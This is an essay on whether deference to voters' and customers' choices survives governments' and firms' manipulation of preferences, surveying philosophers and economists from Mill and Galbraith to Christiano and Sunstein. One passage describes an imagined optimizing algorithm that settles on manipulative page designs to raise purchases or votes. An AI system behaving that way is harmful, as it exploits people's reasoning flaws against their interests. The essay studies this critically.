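# Can deference to popular choice be defended when governments and firms manipulate preferences?

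## What do "the voter knows best" and "the customer is always right" claim?

In democracies, voters choose who governs, and in market economies, customers' purchases decide most of what firms make. Other people then go along with the result. A government that loses an election leaves office even if its ministers think the voters have blundered, and a baker who finds white bread tasteless still bakes it if it sells. Philosophers and economists have long disputed why anyone should go along. The usual short answers are "the voter knows best" and "the customer is always right", and both seem to rest on the idea that people are the best judges of what they want. That idea is harder to defend if governments, parties and firms can shape what people want or their beliefs about how to get it. Some writers conclude that popular choices have lost their authority and that experts or AI systems should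 decide more.

Deference to popular choice means doing what voters choose, or supplying what customers choose, even when one thinks the choice is mistaken. Someone who follows the voters only when she agrees with them is following her own judgement. A preference is a person's ranking of options. It may rest on tastes (tea over coffee), values (a fairer tax over a lower one) or beliefs about what the options will bring (a new bypass will ease traffic). Because such beliefs can be false, a person can sincerely want the bypass and then hate what it does to the town.

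Consumer sovereignty is the principle that customers' choices should determine what an economy produces. The economist William Hutt coined the term in 1936, but the comparison between buying and voting is older. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* traces it to Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that in the market "every penny gives a right of vote". The encyclopedia article *Consumer Sovereignty* distinguishes the principle from freedom of choice, which people often confuse with it. Freedom of choice is a procedure in which people trade what they own as they like, whereas consumer sovereignty concerns what the economy is for. A central authority could respect people's wants without letting them choose anything, by using a questionnaire to find out what they want and then supplying it. On the article's account, an economy should be judged by how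 well it fulfils wants, and purchases are good evidence of wants only to a first approximation. Much of the trouble with manipulation comes from this gap between what people buy and what they want.

### Four reasons for deferring

The slogans suggest that we should defer to people's choices because people know themselves best. The classic source is John Stuart Mill, who held in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman knows his or her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. In the chapter on the limits of laissez-faire in *Principles of Political Economy*, he allowed many exceptions to the idea that buyers are the best judges of what they buy. The chief exception was education, since people who lack it are poor judges of it. Self-knowledge gives us more reason to defer to people's tastes than to preferences that rest on a belief about how a pension fund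 or a tariff will turn out, because nobody learns that by introspection.

A different reason to defer to popular choice is that many people may judge well together. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters face a question with a right and a wrong answer, and each is independently more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. Under this result, known as the jury theorem, a majority of three voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. Voters only have to do slightly better than chance on a question they all share, so the argument doesn't require special insight into their own interests. The Italian jurist Bruno Leoni (1991), in *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, objected that on some questions only a few people have the knowledge the decision requires, and then it makes little sense for the many to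 instruct the few. His objection concerns how often Condorcet's conditions hold, which only evidence about actual voters can settle.

One can also defer to popular choice because each person has an equal claim to decide matters that affect everyone, whatever the choosers know. If people disagree and cannot wait, it is better for more voters to tell fewer what to do than the reverse, as the political economist Anthony Downs put it in a passage that Leoni quotes. Leoni thought this was confused, because under majority rule 51 voters out of 100 count as if they were all 100, and the other 49 count for nothing. That is true of the outcome, but less clearly true of the claim to a say, which the 49 exercised on the same terms as the 51. The equal claim is weaker in markets, where people vote with money and the rich have more of it. *The Illusion of Consumer Sovereignty in Economic and Neoliberal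 Thought* (Fellner and Spash, 2014) recounts that Hutt saw this problem and wanted public education, progressive income taxes and heavy inheritance taxes to reduce the inequality.

Finally, choice lets people get rid of bad rulers and bad sellers. The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Desmarais-Tremblay quotes, called the market a democracy with an "immediately revocable mandate" because a firm that stops pleasing its customers loses them. A customer doesn't need to know which firm would be best, but she does need to notice that this one has served her badly and have somewhere else to go. Downs hoped that voters would likewise punish representatives whose deals had left them worse off. Leoni was unconvinced, because a representative can always promise that the benefits will come next term. He was probably too pessimistic, since incumbents do lose elections, but this reason for deferring to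 popular choice does depend on people finding out how the incumbent has done.

### How a vote differs from a purchase

All four reasons can apply to both slogans, though not with equal force. A vote binds other people, whereas a shopper who dislikes the popular brand of coffee can usually buy another. Mill complained that "self-government" is really government "of each by all the rest", and Leoni wrote that the losing voter gets something he does not want and pays for it as if he had wanted it. The appeal to self-knowledge is therefore weaker in politics, since even a voter who knows her own interests perfectly is also deciding for neighbours whose interests she knows less well than they do. Manipulating half the voters also affects the other half, because the result binds them too.

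A single vote rarely decides the result. In *Vote et marché*, the French version of his article on voting and the market, the economist James Buchanan (1954) pointed out that a buyer can predict the direct result of her act, while even a voter who foresaw every consequence of every policy could not know which policy would win. Responsibility also differs. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that someone choosing in the market bears the costs and gets the benefits, so she tends to weigh them, while a voter knows that the group will decide whatever she does, and can abstain or choose without much thought. As Econlib's *Public Choice* explains, Downs and others concluded that it is rational for voters to stay ignorant, because informing oneself takes effort and has almost no chance of changing anything.

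Voters also get less feedback than customers do. Someone who buys a bad kettle finds out within days, but someone who votes for a bad budget sees its effects years later, mixed up with those of a recession and a change of minister, and never sees what the rival budget would have done. The difference is one of degree, though. *Consumer Sovereignty* lists purchases from which buyers cannot safely learn by trial and error, such as a house or a dangerous operation, and adds that competition may lower quality where customers seldom come back.

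A person's votes and purchases can also conflict, which makes it hard to say what either reveals. Buchanan describes a man who votes for prohibition and keeps visiting his bootlegger, without any sense of contradiction. In Buchanan's account, people are more likely to consult their values when they choose for the group and their tastes when they choose for themselves. Presumably both of the man's choices show what he wants, in which case "what people want" is not one thing that votes and purchases measure with different accuracy. Buchanan thought that the market brought out more careful choices and left individuals freer, but that voting might bring out more concern for the general interest.

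### Harari's question and the argument under test

In "The myth of freedom", a *Guardian* essay from September 2018, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what is left of both slogans once governments and corporations can "hack" humans. He meant that they could use biological knowledge and a great deal of computing power to predict people's choices and then re-engineer their feelings. They would only have to know you "a little better than you know yourself", and he thought most people don't know themselves well. Harari also tied the slogans to a belief in free will, which he rejects and which Mill set aside as a separate subject in the opening sentence of *On Liberty*. But his point about self-knowledge matters most for deference. In an interview from the same year, *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari*, he said that liberals assume "privileged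 access to your own inner world", and that this is why feelings count as the highest authority in politics and economics.

Harari's essay defends liberal democracy as more benign than its rivals and as the system that least restricts debate about humanity's future. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari (2018) also warned that AI could concentrate power in a small elite, which is a reason against giving more power to those at the top. So it would be unfair to attribute all of the following argument to him, although much of its first half comes from him. Manipulation here means influence that exploits flaws in a person's reasoning or attention and leads them to a different conclusion than sound reasoning would have.

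1. Popular choice deserves deference because it shows what people want and know to be good.
2. Governments and firms manipulate many choices.
3. A manipulated choice does not show what people want and know to be good.
4. So a manipulated choice deserves no deference.
5. A decider less open to manipulation, whether an expert or an AI system, should decide instead.

Step (4) follows only if (1) states the only reason for deference. A thermometer with a candle under it no longer shows the temperature of the room, and since it has no other use, one may as well ignore it. If ballots and purchases only measured what people want, manipulation would give us the same reason to ignore them. But if people also have an equal claim to decide, or need the power to dismiss whoever rules or supplies them, their choices can have authority even when those choices are poor evidence of what they want.

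This is hardly a loophole that someone invented to rescue the slogans. Hutt himself had grave doubts about whether consumers know their own best interests, and he thought that habit and other people's influence largely formed their tastes. He defended consumer sovereignty anyway, because he valued liberty and tolerance and thought that they let people live together in peace. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt cared about who holds power in a free society and paid only passing attention to consumers' welfare. His defence, on Persky's reading, which Fellner and Spash quote, "requires no assumptions concerning the self-knowledge and rationality of consumers". The biologist Jerry Coyne made a related reply to Harari on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018): one can support liberalism because trial and error has shown that it makes good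 societies, whatever one thinks about the will. (Coyne also doubted that the hacking was anywhere near.)

Deference may still fail, because manipulation may damage the other reasons for it too. A more careful version of the argument would try to show that each of those reasons fails. Even then, step (5) would need further support, because a choice's loss of authority does not by itself give authority to anyone else. In an example from *Consumer Sovereignty*, a patient who lets a doctor choose the treatment has delegated the decision, and the doctor serves the patient's interests. The public has not delegated its decisions to an expert who steps in because people have been fooled.

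### Three cases

The reasons come apart in practice, and three invented cases help to keep them apart.

A streaming service lets people subscribe with one tap, but to cancel they must telephone during office hours and listen to two offers to stay. Many keep paying for months after they stop watching, and the firm records every payment as a sale. Some of this is due to obstruction and some to forgetfulness. Either way, the subscribers know they want to stop and would say so if asked. By keeping them from acting on that wish, the firm has made it hard for them to dismiss it as their supplier.

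In the second case, a country holds a referendum on leaving a trade agreement, and the vote splits 51 to 49. Both campaigns have bought data on the voters and sent each group its own half-truths, which are accurate but omit the fact that would change the reader's mind. Voters' knowledge of themselves helps little, because the question is mostly about what leaving would do. Whether voters still judge well as a group depends on whether their errors offset one another. Everyone still had one vote. Setting the result aside because the winners manipulated voters would give the decision to the losers, who did the same.

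The third case is an incumbent president who controls the broadcasters. The ballot is secret, the count is honest, and an opposition candidate is running. But most voters have heard nothing about the clinics that closed in other provinces, and they re-elect the president based on the record they saw on the evening news. The power to dismiss a bad ruler fails when people need it, and the voters' errors all favor the president. Of the three cases, this one best supports step (4), but it is awkward for step (5) because the president would appoint the experts or buy the AI system.

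## When does influencing a choice become manipulating it?

The argument against deference depends on manipulation being common and on manipulated choices being unreliable evidence of what people want. A wide definition of manipulation makes the first claim easier to show and the second harder. If every advertisement with music counts as manipulation, then manipulation is common, but many people who buy the advertised product wanted it anyway, so their choice still shows what they want.

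Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them one sensible option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten ways one person might get another to change plans, including charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and making the other person doubt their own judgement. People call all of these manipulation, but nobody has yet found an uncontroversial definition that covers them all and excludes harmless behaviour.

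### Four definitions and their counterexamples

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it does too little to engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that people often reason badly without noticing and pass their bad reasoning on. A man who sincerely believes in a worthless remedy and uses a sloppy statistic to talk his sister into it has done little to engage her reflection, but he hasn't manipulated her. Graphic warnings about smoking are also a problem for Sunstein's definition. They may give smokers no new information and work mainly through disgust, yet few people would accuse the health ministry of manipulation.

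Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, reworded the definition to say that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective choice. The brother probably isn't manipulating his sister under this definition, since he respects her judgement as much as his own. In the preface to the same book, *Manipulation*, Sunstein says that manipulation is often, but not always, a kind of trickery, and concedes that no definition captures all of it. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone manipulates them without trickery, since they know exactly what she is after.

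On another definition, which Christiano takes from the philosopher Allen Wood, a manipulator undercuts or subverts the other person's rational abilities. Some manipulators do this, for instance by frightening people. But a seller who lies about a car's mileage exploits what the buyer doesn't know and leaves those abilities intact. The lie works only if the buyer reasons correctly that a car with low mileage is worth more.

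On Christian Coons and Michael Weber's account, again as Christiano reports it, someone manipulates if he doesn't care whether the other person comes to the belief or action in a justified way. That leaves out the regretful manipulator, who would much prefer to give reasons but expects them to fail and cares more about changing the other person's mind. The account may also be too broad. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, retell an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office without caring about it herself. They think she manipulates her voters, because she treats them purely as instruments. Christiano says of a similar case that the person is manipulative but that it isn't clear she has manipulated anyone. He seems right, at least where deference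 is concerned. Her voters heard good arguments for a conclusion they had reason to accept, so their votes reflect what they want as well as any votes do.

The most influential definition in debates about technology comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. This distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. Under this definition, lying is one kind of manipulation.

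The guilt trip is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A son can see that his mother is trying to make him feel guilty, feel guilty anyway, and drive over for Sunday lunch. Susser and colleagues reply that such a mother has usually tried to hide her strategy and failed. They argue that she succeeds in manipulating him only if he doesn't notice, because once he knows, he can take her influence into account when he decides. That is plausible for some guilt trips, but it doesn't help with the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. Jongepier and Klenk ask whether internet users don't already know what Netflix's auto-play and Facebook's newsfeed are doing to them. If manipulation has to be hidden, it would follow, oddly, that a company could stop manipulating people by becoming notorious, even if they kept watching late into the night.

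### Christiano's definition

Christiano doubts that anyone will find conditions that every case of manipulation meets. He offers a condition that is sufficient for wrongful manipulation and leaves open whether there are other kinds. A manipulates B if A influences B to believe or do something, and

- the influence works through a flawed process of reasoning;
- A knows that it works because B is unaware of the flaw or unable to correct it;
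- their purposes conflict, so that without the flaw B would have gone in a different direction, against A's purpose.

The flaw may be a premise that A knows to be false and B doesn't. It may also be a hasty inference, such as guilt by association, or it may be fear, anger or pride that interferes with B's reasoning. The seller with the false mileage and the regretful manipulator both meet the condition. The brother with his remedy doesn't, because he is unaware of any flaw. Most nagging doesn't meet it either, but that is no objection, because the condition is meant only to be sufficient for manipulation.

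An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better objection. An interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If he tricks her, he exploits a flaw he knows about, against her purposes, and most people think he does right. So meeting the condition may be enough to make an act manipulative but not enough to make it wrong.

Christiano thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation suits democracy badly, because it is mainly about the ethics of the manipulator's motives. He therefore adds what he calls objective manipulation. Here a person or group sets going some process that takes advantage of flaws in people's reasoning, and either intends or at least welcomes the damage to their grasp of the reasons. The process is directed impersonally at many people and succeeds with only some of them, perhaps very few. As long as the harvest is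 large enough, the effort pays. In his example, a recommendation that raises each person's probability of buying something by a tiny amount brings in ten thousand purchases when it reaches ten million people. (He gives the probability as ".001 percent", which would bring in only a hundred. The total needs a probability of one in a thousand.)

The same arithmetic applies to elections. Suppose ten million people vote in the trade referendum and the result is 51 to 49. The winning side leads by 200,000 votes, so it would have lost if just over 100,000 of its voters, about one in fifty, had voted the other way. Manipulation could therefore have decided the referendum even if it reached hardly anyone who voted.

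Christiano adds another condition, that victims must not be responsible for falling for the manipulation. This excludes anyone who had every means of avoiding it and was simply reckless. He needs the condition because he cares about political equality, and he worries about citizens whose schools and jobs never gave them the means to see through a misleading message. But if a misleading leaflet fools a careless voter who could easily have checked it, his ballot is as poor a guide to what he wants as the ballot of someone who couldn't have. Christiano allows that widespread wilful gullibility would damage the quality of democratic decisions. The argument against deference can therefore keep its broader definition of manipulation, which applies whether or not the victim was to blame.

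### Four things an influencer can change

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) observe that what a person does depends at least on her beliefs, her desires and the options open to her, and that online platforms can change all of them. A search engine affects what people believe, a recommender system prompts their desires, and a shop's website can make one product easy to find and hide another. It is also possible to influence a choice without changing any of these, by changing the agenda (which questions people face and in what order) or the framing (how the answers are described). Patients seem more willing to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive and doesn't mention that 10% die.

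Definitions of manipulation that appeal to flaws in the target's reasoning suit beliefs best. They suit tastes less well, because a liking for sweet tea isn't the conclusion of an argument, and it is hard to say where sound reasoning would have led instead. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way they decide. An example by Joel Rudinow, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tests this view. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and takes him in. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules force her to admit him because the officer has asked. People say that the man manipulated both, though he tricked only the officer and merely outmanoeuvred the psychiatrist. The political scientist William Riker studied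 such outmanoeuvring in politics, including gerrymandering and amendments designed to sink a bill, and called it "heresthetic". Voting theorists use "manipulation" differently, to mean casting an insincere ballot to get a better result.

Framing is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention one number first and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Some defenders of deliberate framing conclude that it can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia disputes this conclusion by comparing framing to bumping into people on a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

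### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies the definitions to six cases, including the three invented ones: the streaming service, the referendum (the half-truth) and the president who controls the broadcasters (the censorship). "Too little reflection" is Sunstein's 2016 definition, and "exploited flaw" is Christiano's condition.

| Case | Too little reflection | Undercut reason | Indifference to reasons | Hidden influence | Exploited flaw |
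|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pension plan | Yes, for inert workers | No | Depends on the planner | No, if the form explains it | No, if they would want the plan |
| Navigation app | Arguably | No | Depends on the designer | No | No |
| Emotional but truthful advertisement | Arguably | Only if feeling swamps judgement | Depends on the advertiser | No | Only if the advertiser relies on feeling that misleads |
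| Targeted half-truth | No, if the reader thinks it over | No | Depends on the campaign | Yes | Yes |
| Secret censorship | No, if viewers think it over | No | Depends on the censor | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelling by telephone | No | No | Depends on the firm | Mostly no | Only for the forgetful |

The pension plan is the classic nudge. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use that word for an arrangement that steers a choice without changing the options or what they cost. If an employer enrols everyone who doesn't opt out, many more people end up with a pension. Christiano thinks the designer manipulates workers who stay in from inertia, but not those who read the form and make up their minds. In most cases he doesn't think this is wrongful, because the inert workers would choose the plan if they had time to think. But suppose the employer enrols everyone in an expensive fund that pays the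 employer a commission. Inertia still keeps workers in the plan, but the employer's purpose now conflicts with theirs. The form looks the same, so nobody can tell from it alone which plan manipulates people.

A navigation app is a hypernudge, a nudge that keeps adjusting to new data about the person and others. After a wrong turn it recalculates the route, and the driver follows it without much reflection or any idea how it chose the road. The app doesn't exploit her, because it helps her get where she wants to go. It would if it took money to send her past a chain of restaurants while she believed she was on the fastest road. Some writers find hypernudges unusually opaque, but Christiano points out that he also doesn't know how television advertisements reach him or why a bookshop displays certain books at the front. He thinks the new features are the amount of data, the precision and the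 speed. He also stresses that the effect depends on the person being influenced. Book recommendations at worst waste the time of a scholar who knows the literature, but a similar system could nearly dictate the choice of a frightened patient who knows little medicine, has to decide quickly and is dealing with someone who sells expensive treatments.

Emotional advertisements can influence people without manipulating them. If a charity shows real footage of a flooded town and viewers are moved to give money, their distress may have helped them understand what a flood is like. But the charity manipulates them if it knows that many would decide differently once they calmed down and counts on their giving before then.

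Half-truths matter most for politics, and the first two definitions in the table handle them badly. A voter may reason carefully and well about a leaflet that omits the decisive fact, and still reach a conclusion she would have rejected had she known it. A definition that doesn't count this as manipulation isn't much use in a referendum. Censorship works on voters in much the same way. The president's viewers reason sensibly from the news they get, but they wrongly assume that they would have heard if clinics were closing. If the newspapers came out with blank columns, everyone would know that something was missing. Such open censorship looks more like force than manipulation, though it would still leave voters ignorant of what the columns had said.

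Only the streaming service's forgetful subscribers are making a mistake that the firm can exploit. The firm obstructs those who can't face the telephone call. Sunstein calls such deliberate friction "sludge" and considers it a powerful way of manipulating consumers, although he says sludge is a larger problem than manipulation. Both groups' payments are poor evidence that they want the service, so even a correct definition of manipulation won't cover every choice that fails to reflect what people want.

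### Why private motives should not settle it

In all six cases, judging indifference requires knowing somebody's state of mind, which outsiders can't see. Motives are also often the wrong thing to look for when the purpose is public. Suppose two campaign managers send out the same misleading leaflet, and one knows that it misleads while the other believes it. The leaflet fools both sets of readers equally, and their votes are equally poor evidence of what they want. Looking at motives leads to the opposite error with Gorin's politician, whose motives are bad but whose voters have good reasons.

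Automated systems make the difficulty worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever most increases purchases or votes for a candidate. It might well settle on a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could answer that manipulation requires intent, or that it never did, but according to the encyclopedia many people will probably dislike both answers. One could also hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such a result. This answer is the most useful to a regulator, who can check what a firm tested and what it did about complaints.

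Objective manipulation comes close to such a public standard. It still depends on a state of mind, since the sender must at least welcome the damage to people's reasoning, but that state of mind tends to leave evidence. If a firm's own tests show that customers misunderstand an offer and the firm keeps the offer as it is, outsiders have good grounds for saying that it welcomes the misunderstanding. This approach would not be new in law. The legal scholar Eric Posner argues in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* that common law courts have always treated manipulation as an indirect form of fraud, in which one party notices the other's false assumption and takes advantage of it. On that description, the court needs to know what the trader noticed, and his reasons for keeping quiet matter less.

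Ignoring motive entirely would go too far, because every honest mistake that spread would then count as manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron points out that it would be strange to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to. But she requires only that the manipulator aims to get the other person to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. He need not be aware that he has this aim. A campaign that pays for leaflets is plainly after votes, so the first condition is easy to establish. Motive can still matter in decisions about blame or punishment.

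A harder problem is that someone has to judge where sound reasoning would have led. Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller call certain sales practices manipulative because they find the customers' choices irrational. Anyone who dislikes an election result can call it manipulated for the same reason. When voters have been told a half-truth, a partial check is to give them the missing fact and some time, then ask them again. Those who don't change their minds have a good claim to have meant their original choice.

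## Does it matter where a preference came from?

If a leaflet has misled a voter, someone can give her the missing fact and ask her again. But more information won't help a man who wants a new car because years of advertising have taught him to, if he already knows all about the car and knows that his old one runs perfectly well. If anything is wrong with his choice, it must be how he came to want the car. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the best-known argument that the origin of a preference matters.

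### Galbraith's demons

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that a rich country must keep producing more because its people keep wanting more.

1. The case for producing more consumer goods rests on how urgently people want them.
2. Wants cannot make production urgent if production itself creates them.
3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of its wants.
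4. So in a rich society the urgency of wants cannot justify producing more.

Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" to describe how wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. People see what their neighbours have and want it too, and producers pay advertisers and salesmen to arouse wants. Galbraith thought that a want can't be very urgent if it takes an expensive campaign to arouse it, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told about food.

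To defend (2), he imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. We should applaud the effort to find him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every attempt to satisfy them stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

In the first half of Galbraith's story, demons put wants into the man from outside, and Galbraith would still satisfy them. He even says that wants may have bizarre, frivolous or immoral origins and still deserve to be met. This is hard to reconcile with his remark, on the same pages, that urgent wants must be "original with himself". His better argument is about cases where supplying a good creates the want for it.

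Suppose a household has ten wants and can satisfy eight. A firm then invents a gadget, advertises it and sells them one, so they now have eleven wants and satisfy nine. Two wants still go unmet. The household has gained something if satisfying a want is good in itself, but not if the aim is to leave as few wants unmet as possible. Galbraith's formal conclusion is suitably cautious. He says we can no longer assume that people are better off at a higher level of production, because their welfare "may be the same".

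He also compared economists to a humanitarian who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full. This example doesn't quite support (2). A pedestrian with a broken leg needs a bed urgently, no matter who broke the leg. The doctor's driving matters because stopping him would be a better remedy than adding beds, and because he can't cite his full wards as proof that he is useful.

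### Hayek's reply

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted that people would not want most things if others didn't produce them. He thought that innate wants probably go no further than food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by watching other people enjoy things. But he argued that this doesn't make the rest unimportant. If wants that production creates were worth little, all of literature would be worth little too. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek learned his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope from others. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to do it.

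This reply refutes the claim that urgent wants must originate with the individual. It also shows that the numbers about the household are incomplete, because it isn't enough to know that a want and its satisfaction arrived together. A firm that sold itching powder along with the cure would leave its customers where they started, but someone who has learned to love Austen is not back where she started.

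Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because each firm's efforts compete with other firms' efforts and with the example of other consumers. Econlib's biography of Galbraith gives some evidence for this. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that General Motors' designs simply were the fashion, since it made about half of all American cars, but by 2005 its share had fallen by more than half.

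The fall shows that General Motors could not make people prefer its cars to its competitors', but car makers might together have made people dissatisfied with cars that still worked. Competing firms promote different brands, but they all encourage people to buy. Galbraith later wrote that the management of consumers need not be complete, as long as their behaviour broadly fitted what producers needed.

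Hayek's comparison with schools also leaves out a difference in incentives. A literature teacher gets her salary whether or not her pupils buy books, and if she teaches well they become able to tell her that a poem is bad. A seller gets paid when people buy, so he has reason to keep any method that sells, including one that works only while customers misunderstand something. But profit alone doesn't make his influence objectionable, since Trollope wrote for money too. Nor is a want objectionable just because others planned it for their own benefit, although the teaching notes *Roger Arrington, "Advertising and Behavior Control"* suggest this in a list of unacceptable ways to acquire a desire. A publisher may spend months planning how to interest people in a good novel. Profit gives a seller a motive to exploit people's mistakes, but one still has to find out whether he did.

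Some later defenders of Galbraith reply that he never contrasted innate wants with social ones. On their reading, he thought that all wants came from social life and ranked them by urgency, so that a house mattered more than a second car. That answers Hayek, but only by basing the argument entirely on urgency, so that a want's origin no longer matters. Others treat a contrived want as a mistake, in which advertising has misled the buyer about what he prefers. This would let Galbraith favour redistribution without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which many economists think is impossible. Taking money that a rich man would have spent on something he doesn't really prefer deprives him of little by his own standards. Galbraith probably didn't mean this, but it is the more useful defence here, because a buyer who is mistaken about his own preferences doesn't reveal them when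 he buys.

Economists also disagree about whether advertising changes tastes. Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1977 that it only provides information and that tastes hardly change. Hodgson (2003), in *The Hidden Persuaders*, objects that no evidence could refute the theory behind this, because one can always say that a person whose tastes seem to have changed was pursuing something else all along. The theory also implies, oddly, that people had preferences about goods before anyone invented them. The case for deference doesn't depend on who is right, because a false advertisement damages a buyer's judgement even if her tastes stay the same, and an honest one may change her tastes without doing any damage.

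### Sour grapes

A preference can be suspect even when nobody set out to produce it. Hodgson thinks that most of the shaping of preferences is undesigned, and that laws, customs and firms form people's habits in the ordinary course of life, which in turn form their aspirations. The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, illustrated undesigned shaping with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that a person forms by adjusting to the few options she has.

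He used the fox against utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox from the grapes does no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without, so his preference hardly justifies the arrangement. Imagine a country that has never admitted women to its law schools. In a survey, few women there say they want to be lawyers, and the ministry concludes that the rule harms nobody. The women may be sincere, but their answers are weak evidence of what they would want if the schools were open. Their wants have shrunk to fit what the state allows, much as the wants of Galbraith's consumers grow to fit what producers supply. In both cases, the match between what people want and what they get doesn't show that they are getting the right things.

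Not every such adjustment is suspect. A dancer who injures her knee and deliberately takes up choreography has also fitted her wants to her options. Elster calls this character planning and approves of it, but he has trouble saying how it differs from what the fox does. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects to three of his attempts. Elster calls the fox's process "purely causal", but the dancer's decision has causes too. He also says that the process happens without the fox being aware of it, but so does getting hungry, and that doesn't make hunger suspect. Finally, he says that the dancer's new wants follow from a higher preference about which wants to have. Colburn responds with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wants even more strongly not to have such disobedient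 wishes. If the higher preference wins, she is hardly more autonomous, that is, more the author of her own life.

Colburn's own answer is that the fox is under covert influence, by which he means an influence that could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. The fox can't go on disliking the grapes for their sourness while accepting that he calls them sour because they hang too high. Colburn borrows another example from *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (Crisp, 1987), in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during the film. People who want ice cream in the interval will give its taste as their reason. If they learn about the frames, they may still want some, but they will either want it for other reasons or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving.

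Crisp thought that much ordinary advertising works this way. A customer says she buys a brand of cosmetics to look good, but she actually buys it because the advertisements have linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. She would laugh if the firm spelled out the link. This example is less convincing than the ice cream. Some customers know they are paying for a little adventure, and the teaching notes on Arrington defend such purchases by pointing out that the feeling of adventure, though only a feeling, is real.

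Even if Colburn has correctly distinguished the dancer from the fox, he has not answered Elster's question about justice. A prisoner may know that she stopped wanting to travel because she is in prison, and may have trained herself to stop. This change is not covert, and she is probably happier for it, but her contentment gives the governor no reason to keep her in prison.

### Would the person accept how she came to want it?

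The philosopher Robert Arrington defended advertising with a simpler test, which counts a desire as a person's own if she accepts it as hers. A woman who wants a face cream and is content to want it has an autonomous desire, even if an advertisement gave it to her. One objection is that if advertising had formed her whole character, she would be content with whatever it had made her want.

Philosophers make the same objection with the example of psychological twins. *Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) describes two people who have exactly the same beliefs, values and desires. One developed them in the usual way, but a team of brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. Most people think that only the first holds her values autonomously, yet the twins' present states of mind are the same. Harry Frankfurt, who developed the idea that autonomy depends on endorsing one's desires, seems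 to accept that the twins are equally autonomous. Those who disagree have to look at the twins' histories.

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, proposed such a historical theory. As Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes it, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if

- she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
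- nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

To pass Christman's test, the man with the new car would have to find nothing to resist in how his preference was shaped by the advertisements, the sight of his neighbour's driveway and the salesman's remarks about his old car. Christman does not rule out any process, because he argues that someone might autonomously want her choices formed even by one that seems to threaten autonomy. For example, a smoker might pay a hypnotist to give her a distaste for cigarettes.

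Christman (1993) replied to Mele in *Defending Historical Autonomy*. He admitted that accidents could affect what a person would have resisted, and that she may judge a desire and its history differently. For example, she can love playing the piano but hate how a crotchety old teacher taught her. In a later version of his test, he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after sustained reflection on it in light of its history. The pianist passes this test. But Weimer objects that the person's present state of mind determines her response, so the brainwashed twin may pass too.

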